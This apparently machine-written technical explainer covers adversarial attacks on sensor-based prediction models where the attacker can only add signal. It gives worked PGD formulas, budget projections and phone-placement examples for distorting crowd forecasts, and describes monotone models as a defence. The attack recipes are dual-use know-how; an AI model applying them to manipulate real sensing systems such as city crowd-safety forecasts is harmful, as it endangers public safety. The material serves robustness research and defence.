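# Adversarial attacks on sensor-based prediction when the attacker can only add signal

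## Sensors, predictions and attackers who can only add

A sensor-based prediction system measures one thing and uses the readings to estimate another, often something that has not happened yet. Driver-assistance systems use camera images and laser returns, and some cities estimate crowds from mobile phone signals. Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate interference with such systems and defences against it. Much of the literature assumes that an attacker can raise or lower each number that enters a model. An attacker outside the computer usually has less freedom. For example, an attacker can brighten a scene with a lamp or raise a crowd count with a bag of phones, but cannot use them to remove daylight or other people's phones. How much this limits the attacker depends on the sensor, how its readings are processed, and the model.

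### The sensing chain

A crowd forecast for a city district might use a count of the phones there. A sensor has to turn the physical quantity, the number of phones present, into data. In *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide a modern sensor into four parts: a transducer, which converts a physical stimulus into an electrical signal; conditioning circuits, which amplify, filter and digitise that signal; an interface, which passes on the result; and a power supply. In the phone counter, a base station's antenna and receiver convert the phones' radio signals into data, and software counts the phones.

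The next step is preprocessing. *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models* (Ali, Butt and colleagues, 2023) divides each count by 1,000 and caps the result at 1, so 400 becomes 0.4, while 1,000 and 3,000 both become 1. The paper's data set, TaxiBJ, splits a city into a 32 × 32 grid and gives the number of devices that flowed into and out of each cell every half hour. The model takes the latest map of these counts and several earlier ones, and predicts the map for the next half hour. The prediction then informs a decision, such as closing a station entrance or sending stewards to a street.

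Seoul uses a similar chain, though to estimate present crowds. Under the city's safety plan for Halloween 2026, officials would use density estimates from base-station signals, and would close station entrances or have trains skip stops if crowds built up (김, 2026, *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리*). *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the city's real-time data showed 120,000 to 125,000 people in the Hongdae district that night, which the city classed as "very crowded". The plan also included 361 crowd-detecting cameras, drones and 3,271 safety staff, so a false phone count would have had to pass a check against other evidence before it changed anything. Xiao and colleagues likewise note that, in sensor attacks generally, a wrong reading does not always make the system behave wrongly.

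### Perturbations and budgets

The model receives a list of numbers x and returns a forecast F(x). An adversarial perturbation δ is a change an attacker makes to x to alter the forecast, so the model receives x + δ and returns F(x + δ). The entries of a signed perturbation may be positive or negative, while those of a non-negative perturbation are all zero or greater. With the scaling above, and for values below the cap, an entry of +0.05 represents 50 extra phones in a cell, and an entry of −0.05 represents 50 phones missing from the count.

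Without some limit on δ the problem is trivial, since an attacker who can replace the whole input can get almost any output the model can produce. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) states the usual conditions, which are that the distortion must stay below a bound and that the altered signal must remain a legitimate signal of its kind. A phone count of −12 fails the second condition even if the change that produced it was small.

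The two most important bounds here are the per-reading budget ε, which caps the change to each reading so that −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε, and the total budget B, which caps the sum of the absolute changes over all readings. Researchers on images mostly use ε, because a small change to each pixel is hard to see. B is closer to the real constraint for an attacker who has to buy, carry and power devices, since even a small ε can allow a large total change. Ali and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1 in their digital attacks, which means 10 to 100 phones per cell. An attacker who used the full 0.1 on the inflow of all 1,024 cells would need 102,400 phones to arrive within one half hour. The largest device budget in their physical attacks was 10,000, enough to reach that limit in at most 100 cells.

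### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker does not and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a range of gray-box attackers in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights. They say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can also train a surrogate model that imitates the target, compute a white-box attack on the surrogate, and hope that the attack transfers to the target.

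An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from its access to the model's input. The physical attacker of Ali and colleagues knows every weight of the crowd model but can change its input only by placing devices in the city. Knowledge of the sensor is separate from both. Xiao and colleagues rate attacks by how much the attacker must know about the hardware, and blinding an optical sensor with a strong laser requires almost no such knowledge, because all optical sensors saturate, meaning that their output stays at its maximum above some level of light.

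An untargeted attack succeeds with any sufficiently wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. An attacker who wants Seoul's forecasts to be useless has an untargeted goal. An attacker who wants the forecast to show a nonexistent crowd at one station at nine o'clock, or to leave out a real crowd, has a targeted goal.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to compute δ with white-box knowledge is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from some permitted perturbation, often zero, and calculates the gradient, which gives for each entry of δ the direction in which the attacker's error would grow. The attacker then moves every entry a small step the other way. Any entry that has left the permitted range goes back to the nearest permitted value, which is the projection, and the cycle repeats, commonly some hundreds of times. For a targeted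 attack with desired forecast y\*, one step is

δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ − α · sign( ∇ (F(x + δₖ) − y\*)² ), −ε, ε )

where k numbers the steps, α is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ, "sign" keeps only the direction for each entry, and "clip" performs the projection. For an untargeted attack, y\* becomes the true outcome and the minus sign in front of α becomes a plus, so that the error grows.

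For an attacker who can only add, Ali and colleagues replace the range from −ε to ε with the range from 0 to ε. Suppose the step size α is 0.01, δ is zero for some district, and more phones there would move the forecast further from y\*. The signed attack changes δ to −0.01, which means ten fewer phones. The one-sided attack takes the same step, but the projection returns δ to zero, so the attacker adds no phones there and has to change the forecast through other districts. A total budget B requires a further projection, which reduces or removes changes until their sum is within B.

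### Editing data and changing the world

*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) distinguishes logical access, in which the attacker edits the classifier's input directly, from physical access, in which the attacker can only alter the sensor's surroundings. An attacker with logical access can lower a reading as easily as raise it. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) demonstrate both kinds of attack on a neural network that estimates heart rate from slight colour changes in video of the face. Their unconstrained digital attack could raise or lower every colour value of every pixel in every frame by one unit on a scale from 0 to 255. Their physical attack used a light-emitting diode below the chin, a simple lamp that can add light to the face but not subtract it. Attackers who place a heater beside a thermometer,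 aim a laser at a range sensor or carry a bag of phones to a crossing are limited in much the same way.

A physical attacker loses more than the ability to subtract light. The diode casts the same light over the whole face, so the attacker cannot control individual pixels. The attacker also cannot measure the victim's pulse and adapt to it in real time. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such attacks, attributes the general difference between physical and digital attacks to two extra stages. Someone has to manufacture the perturbation, and a sensor then has to record it in whatever light and weather, and at whatever distance, the attack takes place. Some of the pattern is lost at each stage. When a physical attack does worse than a digital one, the comparison alone therefore cannot show how much of the loss comes from the ban on subtraction.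 Speth and colleagues dealt with this by imposing their constraints one at a time in digital tests before testing with a lamp.

### Three levels at which a perturbation can be non-negative

"The attacker can only add" is ambiguous because it can refer to three stages of the sensing chain, and a perturbation that is non-negative at one stage may not be at the next. At the emitter, it means that the attacker's device adds energy or objects to the world and removes none. In the sensor reading, it means that the attack lowers no reading. In the model's input after preprocessing, it means that δ ≥ 0, as in the formulas above.

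Adding energy to a sensor can lower its reading. In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) directed radio waves at the circuits of temperature sensors and found that the reading rose or fell depending on the frequency. The waves entered through the amplifier, a route the designers never intended for measurement, where more energy does not necessarily produce a higher temperature reading. Even light that enters a camera through its lens can darken parts of the image. *GhostImage* (2020) points out that automatic exposure control may respond to a bright source by darkening the rest of the picture.

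A camera's image processing can lower a model's input even when the attacker only adds light. Many cameras use high dynamic range imaging, which fuses several exposures of different lengths into one picture. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, shone pulsed light at such cameras. The pulses added light to some of the exposures, but on some devices they made the fused picture darker. Simpler preprocessing can have the same effect. Some pulse detectors take the differences between successive video frames, so a flash that brightens one frame by 5 units gives a difference of +5 followed by one of −5.

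Ali and colleagues process phone counts in a way that preserves the property. An extra phone raises the count n, and min(n/1000, 1) never falls as n rises, so the model's input either rises or, at the cap, stays the same. Other preprocessing could break the property. If the forecaster used each district's share of all phones in the city, a district with 1,000 of 10,000 phones would have a share of 10 per cent, and an attacker who added 1,000 phones to another district would lower that share to about 9.1 per cent.

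The third level usually matters most to defenders. If a model is monotone, meaning its output never falls when any of its inputs rises, attackers who can only raise those inputs cannot lower its output. This guarantee does not cover a lamp that darkens the picture, because darkening lowers some of the inputs.

### Attackers who can subtract

Many physical attackers can also reduce the signal. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists both projecting a shadow and emitting a laser as ways to attack without touching the target. Black stickers on a road sign reduce the light it reflects. An attacker may also cover a light sensor, stand between a range sensor and an obstacle, or remove the object the sensor is meant to detect. In the phone example, someone might persuade people to switch off their phones.

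Signal is "added" relative to a baseline, which can include the attacker's own devices. If an attacker keeps 500 phones running in a district for months, they become part of the forecaster's baseline, and switching them off lowers the count below it. The non-negative model assumes that the attacker's devices were absent when the baseline formed, and an analyst should check this before relying on the model.

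### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical result can cover every perturbation in a permitted set, including those nobody has tried, but the set may not describe every change that occurs in practice. For example, a theorem that assumes inputs can only rise does not apply to a camera that darkens the image.

In a simulation, researchers alter recorded data and run a model on it. Ali and colleagues could test the effect of thousands of phantom phones without moving a real one, and learn how the forecast responds to a given pattern of counts. Such a study does not show whether anyone could bring 10,000 phones to the right cells unnoticed.

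Laboratory experiments with real emitters test the physical part of the chain, and researchers discovered through them that added energy can lower a reading. However, the experimenter chooses the conditions. Xiao and colleagues warn that studies tend to adopt threat models that favour the attack and may exaggerate its practicality. Domeke and colleagues separated their evidence from simulation, tests on individual cameras, and a case study with a stationary driver-assistance unit. In the case study, the unit's display stopped showing its planned path, and they declined to attribute this to any particular component.

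Field incidents are the only direct evidence of what attackers actually do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. However, incidents that nobody notices go unrecorded, and recorded incidents seldom include a control condition that would distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault.

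## How the limit changes the attacker's optimisation

An attacker who cannot lower readings has fewer perturbations to choose from. How much this weakens the attack depends on the model, the kind of budget, and whether the attacker wants to push the forecast up or down. For a linear model, short formulas give the exact loss in the attack's effect. The formulas below for signed perturbations come from published work. Those for non-negative perturbations, the offset identity and the worked examples are original and can be checked by hand.

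### A cap on each reading

A linear forecaster multiplies each reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. A perturbation δ changes this forecast by Σ wᵢδᵢ, whatever the original readings were, so the attacker can choose the change to each reading separately.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the forecast and may change each reading by at most ε. A signed attacker raises every reading that has a positive weight and lowers every reading that has a negative one:

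signed gain = ε · Σ |wᵢ|

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, a paper on attacks against image classifiers, write this perturbation as ε · sign(w). A non-negative attacker can use the positive weights in the same way, but has to leave the readings with negative weights alone:

non-negative gain = ε · Σ max(wᵢ, 0)

To lower the forecast, the non-negative attacker raises the readings with negative weights instead, and the forecast falls by ε · Σ max(−wᵢ, 0).

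With w = (3, −2, 1, −4) and ε = 0.1, the signed attacker can move the forecast by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 in either direction. The non-negative attacker can raise it by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4 or lower it by 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6. These two shifts add up to the signed attacker's 1.0, as they would for any weights, because each weight counts towards only one direction. The limit therefore always halves the width of the range of forecasts the attacker can reach, here from 2.0 to 1.0, but it rarely cuts both ends equally. If every weight were positive, which is the linear case of a monotone model, the non-negative attacker could raise the forecast as far as the signed attacker could, but could not lower it at all.

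For small enough input changes, a neural network's output changes approximately linearly, with the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. The formulas then estimate how much an attacker can gain near the original input, but they become less reliable as ε grows.

The sensor's range may lower the cap. With the crowd model's scaling, a district that already has 960 phones can rise by only 0.04 before its reading stops at 1, even if ε is 0.1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that two such ranges combine into one, so a single clipping step enforces both. Each reading then has its own ε in the formulas above.

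### A total budget

With a total budget B and no other cap, the attacker should put the whole budget into the reading where a unit of change moves the prediction furthest in the intended direction. An attacker who can add or subtract signal chooses the reading with the largest absolute weight, as in Croce and Hein's solution, and gains B · max |wᵢ|. An attacker who can only add signal and wants to raise the prediction chooses the reading with the largest positive weight and gains B · max(wᵢ, 0), where the maximum runs over all readings. If no weight is positive, the gain is zero.

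If B is 0.15, which is 150 phones in the crowd model's scaling, the signed attacker can move the forecast by 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 in either direction. The non-negative attacker can move it up by only 0.45, by raising the first reading, but can still move it down by the full 0.6, by raising the fourth. In general, raising the reading with the largest absolute weight always moves the forecast in one direction at the full signed rate. A non-negative attacker under a total budget therefore matches a signed one in at least one direction, whereas under caps alone this happens only if no two weights have opposite signs.

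Many attackers face both kinds of budget because they own a limited number of devices and can put only so many in one place. Croce and Hein prove that the attacker then finds the best signed perturbation of a linear function by sorting the readings from largest to smallest absolute weight, changing the first as far as its cap allows, moving on to the next, and stopping when the budget runs out. In their case the caps come from the range of permitted pixel values. An attacker who can only add signal follows the same procedure after removing every reading whose weight has the wrong sign. With ε = 0.1 and B = 0.15, this attacker raises the output most by adding 0.10 to the first reading and the remaining 0.05 to the third, for a gain of 0.35.

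| Budget, for w = (3, −2, 1, −4) | Signed, either direction | Non-negative, up | Non-negative, down |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 for each reading | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B = 0.15 in total | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Because the attacker's gain under a total budget depends on the largest weight, a model that spreads its weight over many readings is harder to manipulate with a few devices. Malware researchers have studied this closely because attackers in their field also face a one-sided limit. Adding an unused permission does not harm a malicious app, but removing a feature may break it. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tested five classification algorithms against attacks that add a small number of features. Detectors whose decisions rested more evenly on many features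 tended to be more robust. One of the five algorithms was a linear classifier trained with a limit on the size of each weight, which directly reduces the max(wᵢ, 0) in the formula.

### Half the radius plus an offset

The range from 0 to ε has its midpoint at ε/2 and extends ε/2 to either side. Any non-negative perturbation within the cap is therefore a uniform offset plus a signed perturbation of half the size:

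δᵢ = ε/2 + sᵢ, with −ε/2 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε/2

For a linear model the offset contributes (ε/2) Σ wᵢ, which the attacker cannot influence, and the best choice of s contributes (ε/2) Σ |wᵢ|. Together they give

ε · Σ max(wᵢ, 0) = (ε/2)(Σ wᵢ + Σ |wᵢ|)

In the example, the weights sum to −2 and their absolute values sum to 10, so the right-hand side is 0.05 × (−2 + 10) = 0.4, as before. For the downward attack, we subtract the sum of absolute values instead of adding it, which gives 0.05 × (−2 − 10) = −0.6.

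The equation holds only for linear models, but the equivalence between the two ranges holds for any model. An attacker who can add up to ε to each reading of x has the same options as a signed attacker who starts from x + ε/2 and can change each reading by up to ε/2 in either direction. Software written for signed attacks therefore needs only a new starting point and half the radius. Likewise, a proof that no signed perturbation of size ε/2 changes a model's output around x + ε/2 also covers every non-negative perturbation of x up to ε.

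Researchers who attack cameras with projectors use the offset. A projector cannot darken a scene, but it can light it with uniform grey and then dim parts of that light. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, lit a stop sign at level 140 on the projector's scale of 0 to 255. Relative to that grey, a pattern can brighten a spot by up to 115 levels or darken it by up to 140. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, also begin with a plain grey projection and clip each update to the range the projector can produce. Both papers measure the perturbation from the grey-lit scene, so the grey light does not count against the budget. Someone who had seen the scene before the projector came on would therefore notice a larger change than the papers report.

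A lamp can easily supply the offset because it lights everything at once, but an attacker with a total budget has to use part of it on the offset for each cell. Suppose an attacker with phones wanted to imitate every signed perturbation of total size r over the 1,024 cells of the crowd map. The whole reduction might fall on a single cell, so each cell needs an offset of at least r phones, and increases need up to r more, for a total of 1,025 × r phones. The largest physical budget that Ali and colleagues tried was 10,000 phones, which keeps r below ten. The identity is still correct, but it is of almost no use to attackers limited by their number of devices.

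### Models that ignore offsets

Some models give the same output when every reading rises by the same amount. A linear model does this if its weights sum to zero. Replacing the −4 in the example with −2 gives w = (3, −2, 1, −2), and the non-negative attacker can then move the forecast by 0.4 in either direction, half of the signed attacker's 0.8. For a nonlinear model with this property, the offset in the identity doesn't change the output, so only s matters. A non-negative attacker with cap ε can therefore produce exactly the outputs that a signed attacker with cap ε/2 can.

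Common preprocessing steps make a model insensitive to offsets. Suppose a light sensor is read at regular intervals while a lamp repeatedly adds 0, 2, 4 and 2 units. Subtracting the average reading changes the lamp's contribution to −2, 0, +2 and 0. Taking differences between successive readings instead gives +2, +2, −2 and −2, and would remove the contribution of a steady lamp. Splitting the signal into frequencies puts the constant part of the light at frequency zero, which an estimator of rhythm ignores. A lamp whose brightness follows (A/2)(1 + sin ωt) never emits less than zero, but after mean removal it contributes (A/2) sin ωt, so the attacker can still push the readings both ways, with an amplitude of half the lamp's peak brightness.

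The ban on subtraction is therefore a weak defence for this kind of model, since the attacker can make up for it with a lamp twice as bright. This works only if the offset is constant over the stretch of data that the software processes and the sensor has room above the original reading. A lamp that comes on halfway through produces a jump that neither averaging nor differencing removes. If the scene already reads 253 on a scale that ends at 255, the sensor saturates and distorts the signal, recording the lamp's 0, 2, 4 and 2 units as 0, 2, 2 and 2.

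Crowd forecasts are different because fifty more phones in every district would look like a busier city, and a useful forecaster ought to respond to that. The term (ε/2) Σ wᵢ then matters, and if most weights are positive, it makes raising a forecast much easier than lowering it.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues state that uniform extra light does not affect most classifiers. An experimenter can check this by switching on the grey light alone. Because the claim depends on how the classifiers behave, it is less secure than the exact cancellation that mean removal provides.

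### Projection and gradient clipping

To attack a nonlinear model, the attacker has to search step by step and apply the limit along the way. For phone counts, Ali and colleagues use projection, which applies the limit after each step. An added amount that rose early in the search can therefore fall later, as long as it does not go below zero.

In gradient clipping, the attacker applies the limit before taking a step, by discarding every part of the gradient that would lower a reading. Each reading then either rises or stays the same, as in the pulse-detection attack of Speth and colleagues.

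Malware researchers had used both approaches earlier. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) added features to a malicious app one at a time, choosing the one whose gradient pointed most strongly towards a "benign" classification. They never removed a feature they had added, but their attack still made the detector misclassify up to 85 per cent of malicious apps. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) allowed later steps to remove features that the attack had added, but never those of the original program. They also compared the versions found along the way and kept the one that best evaded the detector.

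A small example shows how the two methods can end in different places. Let a and b be the phones an attacker adds in two districts, in hundreds, with a limit of 1 for each. Suppose they change the forecast by

F = a + 3b − 4ab

The last term means that extra phones in one district reduce the effect of extra phones in the other. The attacker tries to maximise F, starting from zero and moving each entry by 0.1 per step. The gradient is 1 − 4b for a and 3 − 4a for b. Both stay positive for the first three steps, so either method reaches a = 0.3 and b = 0.3. The gradient for a is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so adding more phones in the first district lowers F.

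Projection now lowers a again while b continues to rise. After ten steps it reaches a = 0 and b = 1, where F is at its maximum of 3. Gradient clipping cannot lower a, so it leaves a at 0.3, raises b to 1 and ends at F = 0.3 + 3 − 1.2 = 2.1. The 30 phones in the first district, which looked useful at the start, reduce the attack's maximum possible effect by 30%.

The physical limit applies only to the perturbation the attacker finally carries out, so the attacker can still reverse earlier steps while calculating it. Gradient clipping, which prevents such reversals, accurately models only an attacker who deploys devices one after another and cannot take them back. It is stricter than necessary for an attacker who plans first and acts afterwards, so a failed attack that uses clipping is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

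If the gradient of each entry keeps the same sign throughout the search, as in a linear model, the two methods give the same result, provided there are enough steps. The number of steps matters because attackers who clip gradients often set the step size to ε divided by that number. An entry then reaches its cap only if it rises at every step, and one that rises in 30 of 50 steps ends at 0.6ε. Many PGD attacks start from a random perturbation to avoid getting stuck in the same place on every run, but an attack that can never lower an entry cannot correct one that starts too high. Neither method is certain to find the best perturbation of a nonlinear model, so a careful evaluation would run both and keep the stronger result.

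Other methods use a penalty instead of hard clipping. *GhostImage* adds one to the attacker's objective that is meant to be lowest at zero and to grow much faster for negative values than for positive ones. This discourages negative values but doesn't forbid them, so the attacker may have to remove some after the optimisation.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compares ways of keeping pixels within their range. It warns that projection can work badly with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones, because clipping unexpectedly changes the point from which the next step starts. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, the gradient can vanish. In the one-sided case, an entry at −0.05 would count as zero, as would −0.04 and −0.06, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction back to the permitted range. The paper's remedy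 is a smooth function that produces only permitted values. Adapted to the one-sided limit, it becomes δᵢ = (ε/2)(1 + tanh uᵢ), where uᵢ may be any number and tanh lies between −1 and 1. As in the half-radius identity, this is an offset of ε/2 plus a signed part of at most ε/2.

All these methods must apply the limit at the right stage of the sensing chain. In Gnanasambandam and colleagues' projector attack, each projector colour affects several of the camera's colours, by amounts that vary with the surface, so a pattern that looks allowable in the camera image may need light the projector cannot produce. They convert each proposed image back into projector levels, clip those levels to the projector's range, and calculate what the camera would record.

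### Projecting onto a total budget

With a total budget the projection takes more than clipping each entry. Suppose a gradient step proposes the values u. The attacker first clips them to the range from 0 to ε and adds them up. If the sum is within B, the projection is finished. Otherwise the attacker looks for the threshold λ at which the budget is exactly used up:

δᵢ = min(ε, max(uᵢ − λ, 0)), with λ chosen so that Σ δᵢ = B

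This is the one-sided version of a projection that Croce and Hein derive for signed perturbations of images. They show how to find λ quickly, even for large inputs, essentially by sorting the entries.

Suppose a step proposes 200, −50, 70 and 20 extra phones in four districts, but the attacker can add at most 100 in each district and 150 overall. Subtracting the threshold of 20 from each number gives 180, −70, 50 and 0. Limiting each result to between 0 and 100 then gives 100, 0, 50 and 0, which uses all 150 phones.

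Enforcing the total first and the caps afterwards can stop the attacker from using the full total. Without the caps, the threshold for a total of 150 is 60, which leaves 140 phones in the first district and 10 in the third. The cap then cuts 140 to 100, leaving 40 phones unused. Croce and Hein found the same fault in earlier attacks on image classifiers, which could not reach part of the permitted set as a result. Correcting it strengthened nearly all of those attacks, and Croce and Hein conclude that earlier work had overestimated how robust some models were. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* also shows that applying two limits in sequence does not generally give the correct projection, though it does for two simple ranges.

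The usual sign step also works poorly under a total budget, because it moves every entry by the same amount. In the four-weight example with ε = 0.1 and B = 0.15, an attacker pushing up from zero raises the first and third readings together until each has 0.075. Each further step adds equally to both, and the projection removes what was added. The gain stays at 0.30, although moving some of the budget from the third reading to the first would raise it to 0.35. Stepping only along the largest entries of the gradient avoids this problem. Croce and Hein's algorithm does so, starting with a fifth of all entries and narrowing the selection as the search continues.

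### When raising everything is the best attack

The attacker needs no search if the caps are the only budget and the output never falls when a reachable reading rises, anywhere within the permitted range. Raising every reachable reading to its cap then maximises the output, because the attacker can start from any other permitted perturbation and raise the remaining entries to their caps one at a time without ever lowering the output. By the same argument, raising every reachable reading to its cap minimises the output if the output never rises with any of them. Readings the attacker cannot reach can affect the output in any way, so a model can meet either condition without being monotone as a whole.

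An attacker in this position gains nothing from gradients or a surrogate model, so keeping the weights secret would not protect such a model. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) found this in simulation in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, where their gradient attack only pushed both reachable queue counts to the maximum.

In other cases, knowing the model still helps the attacker. When the weights have mixed signs, raising every reading may even lower the forecast. In the four-weight example, adding 0.1 to all four readings changes the forecast by 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, although an attacker who knew the signs could have raised it by 0.4. Interactions between readings can also mislead an attacker who knows the gradient only at the starting point. In the two-district example, both gradients are positive at zero, which suggests adding the maximum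 in both districts, but a = 1 and b = 1 give F = 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. The attacker would have placed 200 phones for no effect, when 100 in the second district alone would have achieved the best possible result.

With a total budget B, an attacker benefits from knowing the weights even if they are all positive. An attacker who cannot tell the readings apart and divides B equally among them gains B times the average weight, while one who knows which reading has the largest weight can spend all of B on it and gain B times that weight. The difference is small if the weights are similar and very large if one district's weight is much larger than the others.

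The attacker does not need exact knowledge of the model. If the model is linear and the only limits are caps, the attacker needs only the sign of each weight. If there is also a total budget, the attacker needs only the order of the weights. A surrogate that gets every weight wrong by a factor of two still leads to the same perturbation. A targeted attack requires more knowledge because the attacker has to reach a specific value. To raise the forecast in the four-weight example by exactly 0.2, when the maximum is 0.4, the attacker needs to know the sizes of the weights or have some way to observe the output.

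## Models that added signal cannot push down

A monotone model's output never falls when its inputs rise, so an attacker who can only raise the inputs cannot lower the output. This is true of nonlinear models as well as linear ones, and it lets a defender build an alarm that nobody can silence by adding signal. Researchers developed this defence for spam and malware, where attackers mostly add content to a message or program. No published study seems to have tried it against an additive attack on a sensor, so the support for using it there is only theoretical.

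### The guarantee and its proof

Write x ≤ x′ if no reading in x is higher than the same reading in x′. A model f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Now suppose an attacker adds a non-negative perturbation δ. No entry of δ is below zero, so x ≤ x + δ, and therefore

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x)

When a system raises an alarm whenever f reaches a threshold τ, f(x) ≥ τ implies f(x + δ) ≥ τ, so the added signal cannot turn the alarm off.

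The proof holds for any attack budget, whether the attacker adds 50 phones or 50,000, and even if the attacker knows every weight in the model. The model needs to be monotone only in the readings the attacker can affect.

The guarantee depends on whether the attacker can raise or lower a feature's value, and a designer can sometimes recode the feature to suit. A program with a trusted digital signature is probably harmless, and malware authors can easily remove a signature but can rarely obtain one. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) therefore records a missing signature as 1 and a present one as 0, so that the attacker can only raise the value.

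### Building a monotone model

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes the results through activation functions. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that such a network is monotone if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease as their inputs rise. Raising an input then cannot lower any sum or activation in the first layer, and the same holds for each later layer, so it cannot lower the network's output. The constants may be negative because they do not depend on the input.

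Two simple methods keep the weights non-negative during training. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) set any negative weight to zero after each update. Cooper and colleagues instead calculate each weight as log(1 + eᵛ), which is positive for any v, and let training adjust v freely.

The activation function can also limit what a network with non-negative weights can learn. With the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the network can produce only curves that get steeper or stay straight, so it could not learn that a crowd stops growing when a station is full. Min-max networks, which take the largest of several minima of linear functions, do not have this problem. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), they can approximate any monotone function, and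 later designs apply the constraint to only some of the inputs.

Some engineers discourage violations of monotonicity without ruling them out. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) adds a penalty during training whenever the model's estimate of wear falls as accumulated stress rises. This may improve the estimates, but it doesn't guarantee monotonicity for readings outside the training data, where an attacker would look. Checking a finished network is possible but takes a lot of computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness, which is a good reason to build monotonicity in from the start.

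### Why sums cancel evidence

Many detectors score individual pieces of evidence and then pool the scores. Suppose a program contains one suspicious item with a score of 4, and the alarm threshold is 2. If the detector adds up the scores, an attacker can leave the suspicious item in place and insert five harmless items with a score of −1 each, which brings the total down to −1. If the detector takes the maximum instead, the result stays at 4.

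Real detectors give each item several scores, so max-pooling alone is not enough. For example, one score might measure suspicious content and another harmless content. If the original program has pooled scores of (4, 0), adding an item with scores (0, 3) changes them to (4, 3). Neither pooled score has fallen, but a final stage that subtracts twice the second from the first would now return −2 instead of 4. The final stage must therefore also be monotone.

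The part of the network before the pooling needs no such restriction, as long as it scores each item separately. Adding items then doesn't change the existing scores, so the maximum can only rise or stay the same. With sum-pooling, the total also cannot fall if no item can have a negative score.

### Good words and padded programs

Spam filters were an early target for attacks that only add words. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two common types of filter on 490,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters sum the weights of the words in a message, and words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights. A spammer can append these "good words" until the total drops below the spam threshold.

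Even without access to the filter, a spammer could find good words by comparing ordinary English text with a public archive of spam. Adding about 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam past the first filter, and adding 149 got half past the second. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 29 words for the first filter and 9 for the second, but had to send more than 60,000 tests to find them. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because spammers already used so many of them. The only remedy Lowd and Meek knew of was to retrain the filters often.

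Fleshman and colleagues tested two ordinary spam filters against an attacker with full knowledge of them. Adding 7 words per message defeated one filter completely, and adding 4 defeated the other. They then removed the weakness by training filters without negative weights. Every good word had a weight of zero in these filters, so adding one had no effect.

They also tested MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. Appending an unused section to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past the non-negative version. In theory, none should have got past the non-negative version. But MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding value, and the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware. The appended section replaced some of the padding, so adding content to the file lowered one of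 the model's inputs and removed some of that evidence. Random bytes worked just as well.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) forbade negative weights in an Android malware classifier, which cut the success rate of Grosse and colleagues' attack from 96.7% to zero. The network missed no more malware than before, but false alarms rose from 0.21% to 0.75% of harmless apps. Penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them gave worse results on every measure.

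### The cost of ignoring harmless evidence

Most of the monotone detectors lost more accuracy than Kouzemtchenko's did, because they cannot lower a program's malware score in response to evidence that it is harmless, even when that evidence is genuine.

| Performance without an attack | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv, accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2006 spam, accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
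| Fleshman and colleagues, 2007 spam, accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
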